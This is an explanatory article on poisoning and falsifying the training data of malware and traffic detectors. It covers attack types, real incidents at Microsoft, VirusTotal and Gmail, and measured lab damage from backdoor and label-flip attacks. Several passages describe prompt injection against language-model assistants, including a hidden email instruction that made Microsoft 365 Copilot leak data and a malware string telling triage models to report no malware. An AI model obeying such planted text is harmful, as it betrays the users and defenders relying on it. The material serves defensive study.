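# Testing security models against poisoned and falsified data before deployment

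## What does it mean to poison a security detector?

A security detector is a program that examines files, network traffic or alerts and marks the ones likely to belong to an attack. Many detectors today are trained, meaning that a learning algorithm works out their rules from a large collection of past examples, each labeled malicious or harmless. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with those examples, or with records the detector looks up while it runs, so that it later makes the mistakes the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

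Falsified data, meaning records or labels that misstate what happened, can come from an attacker or from a faulty process, such as an antivirus engine that mislabels an installer as malware. The learning algorithm processes the data the same way in either case.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Mathematically, a detector is a function that gives an item x a score s(x), say between 0 and 1. The item may be a file, an alert or a network flow (the record of one exchange between two machines). The detector raises an alert if s(x) is above a threshold t, and otherwise does not. The threshold a team chooses is the detector's operating point.

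Building a detector takes three sets of labelled data. The algorithm learns from the training set. The team uses the validation set to choose settings, including the threshold, and holds back the test set to estimate how well the finished detector will do on items it has never met. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, uses the first 52 weeks of data for training and the last 12 for testing, so the detector is always tested on files newer than those it learned from. Its label source is VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products over each submitted file. The benchmark labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. It excludes the files in between.

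A detector's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) presents a malware detector that reads a file's raw bytes. The detector caught 16,966 of 17,211 malicious files, a true positive rate of 98.6%, and flagged 253 of 13,022 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.94%. Its overall accuracy was 98.35%.

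Whether a false positive rate of 1.94% is small depends on how many harmless files the detector scans. If a company scans one million harmless files a day, that rate would give its analysts 19,400 false alarms daily. A rate of 1% would give them 10,000, and 0.1% would give them 1,000. Now suppose 100 malicious files arrive as well. The baseline detector of Joyce and colleagues catches 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, so it would find about 94 of the 100, but fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. At 0.1%, at most about one alert in twelve would be real, since the stricter threshold would also miss some of the 94. This is why security teams work at 1% or 0.1%, and why Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need even lower rates.

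The acceptable false-positive rate depends on where a detector is used. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tuned a detector of malicious Python packages for two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, they set the rate to 0.1%. Over 37 days and 91,949 packages, the detector produced about 2.2 false alarms and 2.5 correct detections a day. PyPI had launched a scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives. For a company with only 1,596 packages to monitor, they allowed a rate of 10%, and the security team still received little more than one false alarm a day.

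To keep false alarms at a chosen rate, a team scores a collection of harmless items, ranks them, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares detectors for tampered AI-agent tools and applies this rule to 1,140 sessions in which no attack took effect. For a 1% ceiling, the threshold is the 11th highest score. A 0.1% ceiling would rest on the single highest score, so one odd session would set the detector's threshold. A dozen malicious items wrongly labelled harmless could also fill the top of the ranking and raise the threshold to the level of their own scores.

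### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

Vassilev and colleagues first sort attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens during deployment, when an attacker changes an input to fool a model whose training was left alone. Evasion need not be sophisticated. In one case they recount, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 built to fool it, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image.

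The distinction matters most for repairs. A team that finds an evasive file can add it to the training set with the right label and retrain, but if the training set is poisoned, retraining will reproduce the fault until the team finds the bad records.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which can triage alerts by deciding which ones an analyst should see and which can be closed. The model receives its instructions and data in a single stream of text, so an attacker who controls some of the data, such as a log entry, can plant text that the model treats as an instruction. The attack does not change the model's training, and its effect normally ends with that input.

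NIST classifies tampering with a retrieval store, the searchable collection of past cases that a language model may consult before it answers, as indirect prompt injection because the attack doesn't change the model. But a planted case stays in the store and can mislead every later query that retrieves it. For a defender, that is much closer to a poisoned training record than to a one-off attack, and the remedy is the same as for a poisoned record, which is to find it and remove it.

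### Three kinds of damage

An availability attack makes the detector worse in general, so that it misses attacks or raises many false alarms. In 2008 researchers showed this against a spam filter, using spam messages full of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began sending ordinary mail to the spam folder. A targeted attack changes the verdict on a few chosen inputs, such as one family of malware, and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the detector give the attacker's chosen verdict when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The detector behaves normally on other inputs. Planting a backdoor through data requires the most from an attacker, who must get poison into the training set and later put the trigger into the files they want the detector to misjudge.

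The poisoning ratio measures the size of an attack as the share of training samples that are poisoned. The attack success rate measures how well the attack achieves its goal, as the share of inputs the attacker targeted that the poisoned model gets wrong in the intended way.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, show why both ordinary accuracy and attack success rate are necessary. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a model that draws straight boundaries, fell noticeably, from 90% to 83%. They then planted a backdoor instead, with a small white square as the trigger and a poisoning ratio of 5%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, kept its accuracy of about 95%, but the attack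 success rate was 100%. Although the experiment used digits rather than malware, and a crude trigger, it shows that a backdoor attack can succeed every time while the model keeps its ordinary accuracy.

An attack success rate means little without the rate at which a clean detector misses the same inputs. The EMBER2024 baseline already misses 5.5% of malware at its 1% operating point, so a "success rate" of 6% would show almost no effect from poisoning. The same poisoning ratio can also represent very different numbers of samples. In EMBER2024's training set of 2,626,000 files, 0.1% is 2,626 files. *WAPP* (2026), a study of a web firewall that learns normal requests from live traffic, found that protection of one login field degraded at 0.2% poisoned traffic and broke at 0.5%. With 990 harmless records in the training data, those ratios amount to about two and five poisoned requests. This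 kind of learner is unusually exposed because its task is to accept whatever resembles the traffic it has seen.

### Who controls the label?

Dirty-label poisoning uses samples with wrong labels, such as malware marked harmless. It is the simplest kind to carry out and understand, but the attacker has to corrupt or fool the label source. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, and the attacker does harm through the choice of samples. For example, harmless files that share an odd pattern and are labelled harmless can teach a detector to treat that pattern as a sign of safety.

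Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label poisoning realistic for malware detection in particular, because anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform while antivirus engines supply the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones. They also survive the most obvious check, re-examining each label, because the labels are correct.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

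The NIST taxonomy classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit items and see the verdicts. Everything in between is gray-box. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but they are useful in testing as a worst case. For security products, gray-box attackers deserve more attention than they get. EMBER2024, for example, comes with its feature-extraction code and trained classifiers, so an attacker facing a detector built on it would already know how the detector represents a file and much of the data it was trained on.

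An attacker's capabilities depend on their access. They may control part of the training data, its labels, the inputs at the time of use, the model's parameters or the training code, or they may only be able to query the model. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) also distinguishes between injecting new records and modifying existing ones. An attacker needs access to the team's own storage to modify records, but may need only a public upload form to inject them. Injection has already happened to spam filters and a malware-sharing service.

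Aryal and colleagues list merely lowering the model's confidence as a possible goal of an attack, one that is easy to overlook. When the threshold t is set high to keep false alarms down, a malicious file only has to score slightly below t to escape detection, even if it doesn't look harmless.

### The attack as two nested problems

Researchers write poisoning as a bilevel optimisation, which is one optimisation problem inside another. Let C be the clean training data, D the poison, and T the inputs, with their true labels, that the attacker wants the detector to get wrong. Let θ be the numbers that training adjusts, and L(S; θ) the total error that a detector with those numbers makes on a set S.

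The defender's problem is on the inside. Training picks the θ that gives the least error on everything in the training set, poison included:

θ(D) = argmin over θ of L(C ∪ D; θ)

The attacker's problem is on the outside. Knowing that the defender will train in this way, the attacker looks for the poison that does the most harm on T, within a limit ε on the poisoning ratio:

maximise over D: L(T; θ(D)), subject to |D| / |C ∪ D| ≤ ε

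The kind of attack depends on T. It is an availability attack if T is every input the detector will receive, a targeted attack if T is a handful of files, and a backdoor attack if T is every malicious file that contains the trigger. In targeted and backdoor attacks, a careful attacker also requires that error on ordinary inputs not rise. A clean-label attacker can add only correctly labelled samples to D.

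Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, because each candidate D requires retraining the model, and it also requires C, which the attacker seldom has. A common shortcut is to work out the poison on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. A cruder method is to flip labels at random, which skips the outer problem. Damage measured with random flips is therefore a lower bound, because an attacker who could solve the outer problem would do at least as much harm with the same number of records. The defender has C and D mixed together and does not know which records are which, or what is in T.

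### How three points move a boundary

A toy detector illustrates targeted poisoning. It describes each file by two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how much of the file's content is scrambled and one for how many suspicious functions it calls. The training files form a grid, with one file at every pair of whole numbers, 121 in all. A training file is labelled malicious if its two numbers add up to 11 or more. The detector gives each new file the majority label of its three nearest neighbours in the training set. Its decision boundary, the line where the verdict changes, runs diagonally across the grid.

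The attacker's file is at (8.5, 7.5), well inside the malicious region. Its nearest neighbours are four malicious training files, each about 0.7 away, so the detector flags it. If the attacker adds three training files labelled "harmless" at almost exactly the same point, they become the three nearest neighbours and the detector classifies the attacker's file as harmless.

The three poisoned records create a small region of "harmless" verdicts around the target, covering roughly 2% of the square. No verdict changes more than one unit from the target, and the diagonal boundary stays where it was, because the original files are still the nearest everywhere else. The poisoning ratio is 3 in 124, or 2.4%, but the ratio hardly matters. With a hundred times as many files spread over a map a hundred times as large, the same three records would have the same effect at a ratio of 0.02%.

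The island is this tidy because a nearest-neighbour detector classifies each file by the examples closest to it. A model that can draw only one straight line could not make an island, and the three points would at most tilt the line a little. The large, flexible models that catch the most malware can learn many more local exceptions. A test set reveals such an exception only if some of its files fall inside it and are correctly labelled.

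## Where does false data get in, and has it happened?

A training record for a commercial malware detector often begins as a file that a stranger uploads to a sharing service such as VirusTotal, which passes it to subscribers along with antivirus verdicts on it. A subscriber's software turns the verdicts into a label, adds the labeled file to a training set and later retrains the detector on it. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019), a conference talk, points out that antivirus vendors often rely on such feeds and that users supply most of the files in them.

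Traffic and alert records reach the model by a shorter route. A sensor turns packets into flow records, and a detector learns from them what normal traffic looks like. When an analyst closes an alert, the decision becomes a training label or a past case in a retrieval store. An outsider can add data at several points along these routes.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What the defender can see |
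|---|---|---|
| Public sample-sharing service | An upload form | The file, the upload time and a submitter who may be in disguise |
| Antivirus verdicts reused as labels | A file that a trusted engine will misjudge | The verdicts, but seldom which engine copied which |
| Automatic retraining on new samples | A file that the pipeline will accept | Every training record, if the team keeps old training sets |
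| Baseline learned from live traffic | The ability to send packets to the network | The traffic, with sender addresses that may be forged |
| User or analyst feedback | A user account, or activity that an analyst will misjudge | Who gave each verdict, when and how often |
| Bought or downloaded dataset | Control of the supplier's account or of one of its sources | The finished files, but rarely how the supplier collected them |
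| Retrieval store | An email, ticket or report that the system will index | The stored text and, with logging, the answers that drew on it |

### One false verdict can become many

EMBER2024 requires detections from five unrelated antivirus products before it labels a file malicious. Their agreement is strong evidence only if the products reach their verdicts independently, and around 2010 some did not. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, made 20 harmless programs, created fake detections for ten of them and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. After ten days, by Kaspersky's count, up to 14 other vendors were flagging files from that ten. *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on rival company ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, adds that several vendors flagged only one or two of them, so the copying was less consistent than the figure of 14 suggests.

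Kalkuhl (2010), a Kaspersky analyst, described a separate test by a German computer magazine. The magazine made one clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file. The head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar experiment with two slightly modified clean files. Dr.Web sent them to a testing laboratory and said they were clean, but seven products flagged them. A week later half of the products flagged them, though Dr.Web's own never had.

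These results are old, and they come from companies that were complaining about copycats. By August 2015, when Reuters published the story that iTnews ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, security executives were saying that vendors had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much copying goes on today. They do show why the word "unrelated" matters in a labelling rule, because an attacker who fools one widely copied engine may get the other four votes without having to fool those engines separately.

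Copied errors can also reach the tests. Kaspersky's Securelist post *On the way to better testing* noted that when several scanners repeat a false verdict, a product that correctly leaves the file unflagged looks worse than its rivals. A large test may contain hundreds of thousands of files, and most testers can verify only some of those they use.

### Crafted files at Microsoft

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small file utility as malware. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) traced the fault to hundreds of harmless files that someone had fed into the company's automated systems the day before. The files contained fragments of the detection patterns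 that Microsoft and other vendors used.

In the slides for their talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) put the number of crafted clean files at about 300. All of them came through VirusTotal from a sender using Tor, a network that hides a user's address. Nobody had ever seen the files in circulation. Microsoft's automation misclassified them as disguised malware and wrote a signature, a pattern for recognising a malicious file. It based the signature on code that the crafted files shared with harmless software, so the signature matched that software too.

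About 2,000 more files, this time junk, began arriving on 29 April, and Microsoft narrowly avoided another false alarm. In August two crafted files turned up in the test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. Vendors give samples to aggregators, which share them with testers, and the testers ultimately trust the vendors.

Microsoft observed the files and the false alarms directly, but it could only assume the motive, which it described in the slides as a search for holes in its automation. It did not name a culprit. In the Reuters story, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had spent more than ten years tricking rivals into false alarms. Kaspersky denied this and said it was the target of such an attack in November 2012, when someone tricked it into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam. Reuters had no evidence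 linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

The evidence that other companies received doctored files is stronger than the evidence about who sent them. iTnews quotes AVG's former technology chief as saying that bad samples arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years until early 2013. Avast employees found a wide range of doctored network drivers.

It is less clear that anyone poisoned a trained model. The slides describe automatic classification and signature writing, neither of which requires machine learning. The weakness would also apply to a trained detector, though, because the system automatically built rules from examples supplied by strangers.

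### The VirusTotal case

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case that it attributes to poisoned training data. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The files had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn an original sample into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, yet several vendors began to classify them as the ransomware.

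The entry also states that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family, but it cites no references and reports no measurements of any model before and after. The uploader is unknown, and may have wanted to damage detectors or just to try out the tool. The effect on detectors is also unclear. A detector trained on broken files labelled as ransomware might raise more false alarms on harmless files that resemble them, or it might hardly change.

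MITRE rates the maturity of training data poisoning as "Realized", above "Feasible" and "Demonstrated". The VirusTotal case supports that rating because someone did plant the data, but it includes no measured harm to a detector. McAfee noticed the uploads because so many arrived in so short a time. A handful of files planted over several months would not have stood out in that way.

### Live traffic and user feedback

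A detector that learns normal behaviour from live traffic trains on data from anyone who can send it packets. Any visitor to a website could send the five or so poisoned requests that broke the web firewall in *WAPP*.

The sender's address can be false too. In October 2024 someone sent large amounts of traffic that falsely carried the addresses of Tor network relays. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) describes the traffic as mass attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a protocol for remote login. The attacker aimed it at honeypots (decoy machines that attract intruders) and at networks whose intrusion detection systems send complaints, sometimes automatically, and the complaints went to the relays' providers. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that relay operators received multiple complaints about port scanning before investigators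 found the source and shut it down on 7 November.

Neither account mentions a trained model. But the attacker got false entries into other people's security records without breaking into their networks, and chose whom the entries would incriminate. A detector retrained on those records could have learned to treat Tor relays as attackers of SSH servers. Replies go to the forged address, so the attacker can begin a connection but normally can't complete one, a limit that helps defenders.

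False data can get in through user feedback, which anyone with an account can submit. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Google as "not spam", hoping to shift the boundary that Gmail's spam classifier had learned. They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is a first-hand account from Google, but Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts worked.

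In the 2008 laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used such an attack to make the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. At Gmail's size, 1% would be an enormous number of messages, which may be why the spammers reported so many.

Outsiders can't label alerts directly because they have no account in the security team's alert system, but they can trigger alerts. If some harmless-looking action sets off the same alert every day, analysts will get used to closing it, and a detector trained on their decisions will learn to ignore it too. The team's records show who closed each alert and when, but not whether the decision was right.

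### Downloads and retrieval stores

A team that buys or downloads a dataset depends on the supplier's security as well as its own. MITRE describes a 2025 demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers took over author names that their owners had deleted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and published replacement models at the old addresses. Model catalogues from Google and Microsoft still pointed to those addresses, and the researchers were able to run their own code on the machines that deployed the replacements. The demonstration concerned models, but a training script that fetches a dataset by name alone has a similar weakness.

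Malware inside a model package is an attack on software and need not affect what any model learns. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. Its instructions included running a script that produced fake training output and, on Windows, downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Retraining a model would not help. HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe the machine and change every credential stored on it.

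The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, which HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that "liked" it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, so download and like counts are poor reasons to trust a repository. An attack like this can also lead to data poisoning if the attacker uses a stolen password to edit training records.

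An attacker may be able to write to a retrieval store just by sending an email. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security sent one to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant rather than a security product. Copilot retrieved the message while working on an answer, followed the instructions hidden in it and leaked private data, though the user had never opened the email. According to MITRE, Microsoft has fixed the flaw and there is no evidence that criminals exploited it. A security triage assistant that indexes reported emails also takes in text from strangers.

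A case from June 2025 did involve security tools. The company Check Point found a malware prototype called Skynet that contained a message telling language models to report that they had detected no malware. The message did not work on the models that Check Point tested. MITRE classifies this as prompt injection, but such a message could still lead to a poisoned record if it fooled a triage system that then saved its wrong verdict as a past case.

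### Is poisoning mostly a laboratory threat?

In these incidents, the attackers mostly sent large amounts of bad data, and where the effect is known, it was false alarms. None involved a backdoor of the kind researchers plant in experiments. A sceptic can fairly say that the more subtle attacks are confined to laboratory research. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, for example, describes attacks developed for a white-box setting.

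Attackers also have easier options than poisoning. MITRE records that in 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber found a single string of text that got malicious files past Cylance's detector, without touching its training data. Someone who poisons a feed has to wait for the next retraining and hope that the vendor neither discards the false records nor dilutes them with others.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) make a related criticism in *FRAME*, that most evaluations of attacks on models measure how well a technique works and overlook whether a particular attacker could use it against a particular system. In their method, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one threat actor at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The answers are scores from 0 to 1 for how far the conditions for an attack hold and how severe the harm would be. Software then combines them with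 success rates from published experiments to produce risk scores. This is an improvement, but if those experiments gave the attacker unrealistic access, the risk scores will be too high.

The threat varies widely by attacker. Spammers can buy accounts in bulk and file false reports with little effort, and they do attack this way. A ransomware gang with a single campaign has little reason to wait for a detector to retrain. An employee who can edit labels, or a spy who expects to use similar tools for years, would gain more from a lasting blind spot.

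The usual reply to the sceptic is that successful targeted poisoning leaves little trace, so a shortage of reports is weak evidence of a shortage of attacks. How good this reply is depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that n attacks succeed and that each has an independent chance d of becoming public. The probability that the public hears of none of them is:

(1 − d)^n

If each successful attack had a 50% chance of coming to light, five attacks would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so a lack of known cases would be good evidence that successful attacks are rare. If the chance were 1%, a hundred attacks would all stay hidden about 37% of the time, and a lack of known cases would be very weak evidence.

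For an attack like the one on Microsoft, d is high, because customers complain when their antivirus software quarantines a printer driver. It is probably low for a targeted attack, because even a detector trained on clean data misses some malware. An investigator who finds a missed file can attribute it to ordinary error and has little reason to search the training data.

The reply therefore works for targeted attacks and backdoors, but much less well for availability attacks. Even where it works, it isn't evidence that hidden attacks are common, since one could say the same of any threat that leaves no trace. A team has to judge the risk by who can write to its data and what they would gain from doing so.

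At Microsoft, Batchelder and Jia reviewed three months of past events to see whether anyone had used the company's software as a weapon. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also monitored reports that customers' machines had sent over Tor, in case some were fake, and found none. These results are better evidence than a lack of reported attacks, but the search through past events looked only for false alarms, so it could not have found an attack that let malware through.

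## How much damage can false labels and samples do to a malware detector?

Laboratory studies measure the damage by poisoning a known share of a training set, retraining the detector and comparing it with one trained on clean data. The incidents at Microsoft, VirusTotal and Gmail produced no published comparison of a trained model before and after the attack. In these studies, the damage ranges from barely measurable to almost total. It depends on the poisoning ratio, but much more on whether the attacker wants to harm the detector in general or change how it classifies a few files.

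### Backdoors with correct labels

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2021) measured clean-label backdoors on EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. EMBER's training set had 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 numbers called features. The researchers used a fixed combination of values for a few features as the trigger, added it only to harmless files, and left the correct labels in place. They then tested the retrained detector on malware that carried the same trigger.

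The main target was a set of boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The study counted only malware that a clean detector had caught, so the detection rate started at 100%. With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, and a trigger of eight features, the detector recognised fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the trigger. With 1,500 poisoned files, it recognised fewer than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

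Those results assume an attacker who can give any feature any value found in harmless files. In a real program most features can't be set directly, and when Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to the 17 that can, the same 6,000 files did much less damage. The boosted trees still caught between 56% and 83% of the triggered malware, depending on which of three methods the attacker used to choose the trigger. The trigger that blended in best with harmless files was the least effective. Only 61% to 66% of the altered malware kept its malicious function. The attacker also had to know which features the detector used.

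Malware authors have little reason to protect anybody else's malware, so *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022; presented at an IEEE conference in 2023) describes a backdoor designed to activate only when the trigger occurs together with traits already found in the attacker's own malware family. The experiments used 149,534 Android apps and a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, about 100 harmless apps. Across ten malware families, the attack success rate on the protected family was between 74% and 98%. The same trigger worked on other malware between 9% and 66% of the time, so for some families the backdoor was much less selective than intended.

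The study measured ordinary performance by the F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of alerts that are real:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The clean detector scored 0.926, and the ten poisoned ones scored between 0.923 and 0.928. A tool that inspects finished models for backdoors did barely better than chance. These figures are the best case for the attacker, who had the whole training set and a copy of the model's design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, the success rates against three of the families were 95%, 75% and 49%. When the researchers restricted the trigger to code that they could add to working apps, the success rates against those families were between 79% and 93%.

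### Getting harmless apps labelled malicious

Severi and colleagues kept the labels correct because they thought an attacker would find it extremely hard to control the combined verdict of a group of antivirus engines. That now looks too optimistic for one of the two kinds of labeling error.

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called AndroVenom, which adds inert content that antivirus engines recognise as malicious to a harmless Android app, without changing how the app behaves. The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and every one was flagged, by 13 of 62 engines on average. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps unpacked and rebuilt without the added content, and no engine flagged any of them. They marked the 160 uploads as research samples and had VirusTotal delete them afterwards.

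Thirteen detections are more than many datasets require to label a file malicious. EMBER2024 requires five. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends four, based on a comparison of detectors trained on its data labelled at different thresholds. That is a reasonable way to handle honest mistakes by antivirus engines, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could reach the threshold on purpose. The original EMBER required at least 40 detections, so thirteen would not have been enough, but a threshold that high misses real malware that fewer engines recognise.

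Lan and colleagues then simulated the poisoning, so as not to pollute VirusTotal any further. They had 20,769 harmless apps from Google Play and 20,329 malicious ones from 196 families, about 40,000 in all. They trained on 80% of them, tested on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. They described each app in three ways:

- Drebin features list the permissions, API calls (requests to functions that Android provides) and network addresses found in the app.
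- MaMaDroid features give the probability that one kind of API call follows another.
- MalScan features measure how central certain functions are in the network of which function calls which.

They used the Drebin feature set with a linear support vector machine (which draws one straight boundary), boosted trees and a neural network. They used the other two feature sets with random forests.

The content the attacker adds changes none of these features, so to the detector a poisoned record is an ordinary harmless app labeled "malicious". The researchers picked these apps at random in the availability attack, so the losses are a lower bound on the damage such an attack can do.

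| Features and model | Recall at 0.1% false positives: clean | 1% poisoned | 20% poisoned | Recall at 1% false positives: clean | 1% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 57.3% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 46.7% |
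| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 56.2% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 81.6% |

Labelling harmless apps as malicious makes a detector miss malware because the false positive rate is fixed. The poisoned detector gives higher scores to harmless apps that resemble the mislabelled ones. Keeping false alarms at 1% then requires a higher threshold, and malware that scored just above the old threshold falls below the new one.

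The damage depends heavily on the model. With the same features and apps and 20% poisoning, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 5 points for the boosted trees and by 44 points for the neural network, even though the attack was not tailored to neural networks.

The results for 40,000 apps hardly support the study's abstract, which describes the effect of 1% poisoning as denial of service. At a 0.1% false positive rate, recall fell by less than 4 points for four of the five detectors. It fell by nearly 12 for the neural network, but that detector's recall varied by about as much from one random split to the next. Some of this noise arises because the test set held roughly 4,150 harmless apps, so a 0.1% rate allows only four false alarms. The differences are steadier at a 1% false positive rate, where 1% poisoning lowered recall by 0 to 2 points.

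Mislabelling 20% of the training set clearly damages the detector, but it requires changing the labels of 6,575 apps, or about two in five of the harmless ones. At the scale of EMBER2024, it would require mislabelling more than half a million files.

The damage is easier to see if the team holds recall steady instead. When set to catch 95% of malware, the boosted trees flagged 0.6% of harmless apps after training on clean data, 1.0% after 5% poisoning and 3.0% after 20% poisoning. For a company that scans a million harmless apps, those rates would mean 6,000, 10,000 and 30,000 false alarms. If the company also scans 100 malicious apps, the detector catches 95 in each case, but the share of alerts that are real drops from about one in 64 with clean training data to one in 317 at 20% poisoning. The neural network's false alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 13.9%, which would mean 139,000 false alarms.

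Random label errors are generally much less harmful than deliberately chosen ones. *CITADEL* (2025), an Android detector built to keep up with changing malware, kept an F1 score above 88% after its developers flipped a random 20% of its labels. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered malware to evade detection and labelled it harmless. When such files made up only 0.5% of the training data, the share that escaped the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The false labels all marked malware as harmless, and they were on the kind of file the attacker wanted to get through.

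### Five variants of one app

A rival or a censor may want a detector to block just one app. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok, a harmless app, by adding slightly different variants of it to the training set, all labelled malicious. Five variants, or 0.015% of the training data, were enough to make the linear model, the boosted trees and both random forests flag the unaltered TikTok in every trial at a 1% false positive rate. The neural network flagged it in 80% of trials. Recall on other apps changed by about one percentage point.

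At a 0.1% false positive rate, five variants still got TikTok flagged in 90% of trials with MaMaDroid features and 80% with MalScan. The boosted trees never flagged TikTok with five variants, but they did in 30% of trials with ten, 80% with a hundred and all of them with five hundred. The neural network's rate varied between 20% and 60% without a clear trend. The linear model did not flag TikTok even with a thousand variants.

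A short calculation shows why a stricter threshold demands more copies. Suppose k training records with a false "malicious" label and m records with the correct label have practically the same features, so that the detector must give them all one score s. Many detectors learn by minimising log loss, an error measure that adds −log s for each record labelled malicious and −log(1 − s) for each one labelled harmless. The total for this group is:

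−k log s − m log(1 − s)

The training loss is smallest when the score s equals k / (k + m), where k is the number of false records of the app and m is the number of correct ones. With one correct record, five false ones give a score of 0.83, ten give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the app after five false records, and one with a threshold of 0.98 would need about fifty. Other apps also influence a real model's scores, so the numbers won't match exactly, but the boosted trees followed this pattern.

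The linear model's result is harder to explain, because in the toy detector described earlier a straight line could not enclose a single file. But Drebin produced 732,800 features for these apps, and with that many, a linear model can put some weight on the few that are peculiar to TikTok. That was apparently enough to lift the app over the looser threshold but not the stricter one.

A strict operating point gives a harmless target some protection, but it makes malware easier to hide because the file's score needs to fall less to drop below the threshold.

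This experiment covers only one app, which is so widely used that a real security company might well have it on a list of known harmless software. The researchers also simulated the five variants by changing feature values, rather than building actual apps and following them through VirusTotal into a training set. So although there is direct evidence that engines mislabel altered apps, the evidence that five are enough comes from simulation.

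Lan and colleagues also tried a defence called Deep kNN, which drops training records whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. Against the availability attack, with 10% of the data poisoned and a 0.1% false positive rate, a version that compared eleven neighbours raised the neural network's recall by about 20 percentage points and lowered that of the boosted trees by about as much. It did worse on the random forests. With no poison in the training data, it cut recall with MalScan features from 66.8% to 14.3%, a much larger drop than 20% poisoning would have caused without the defence.

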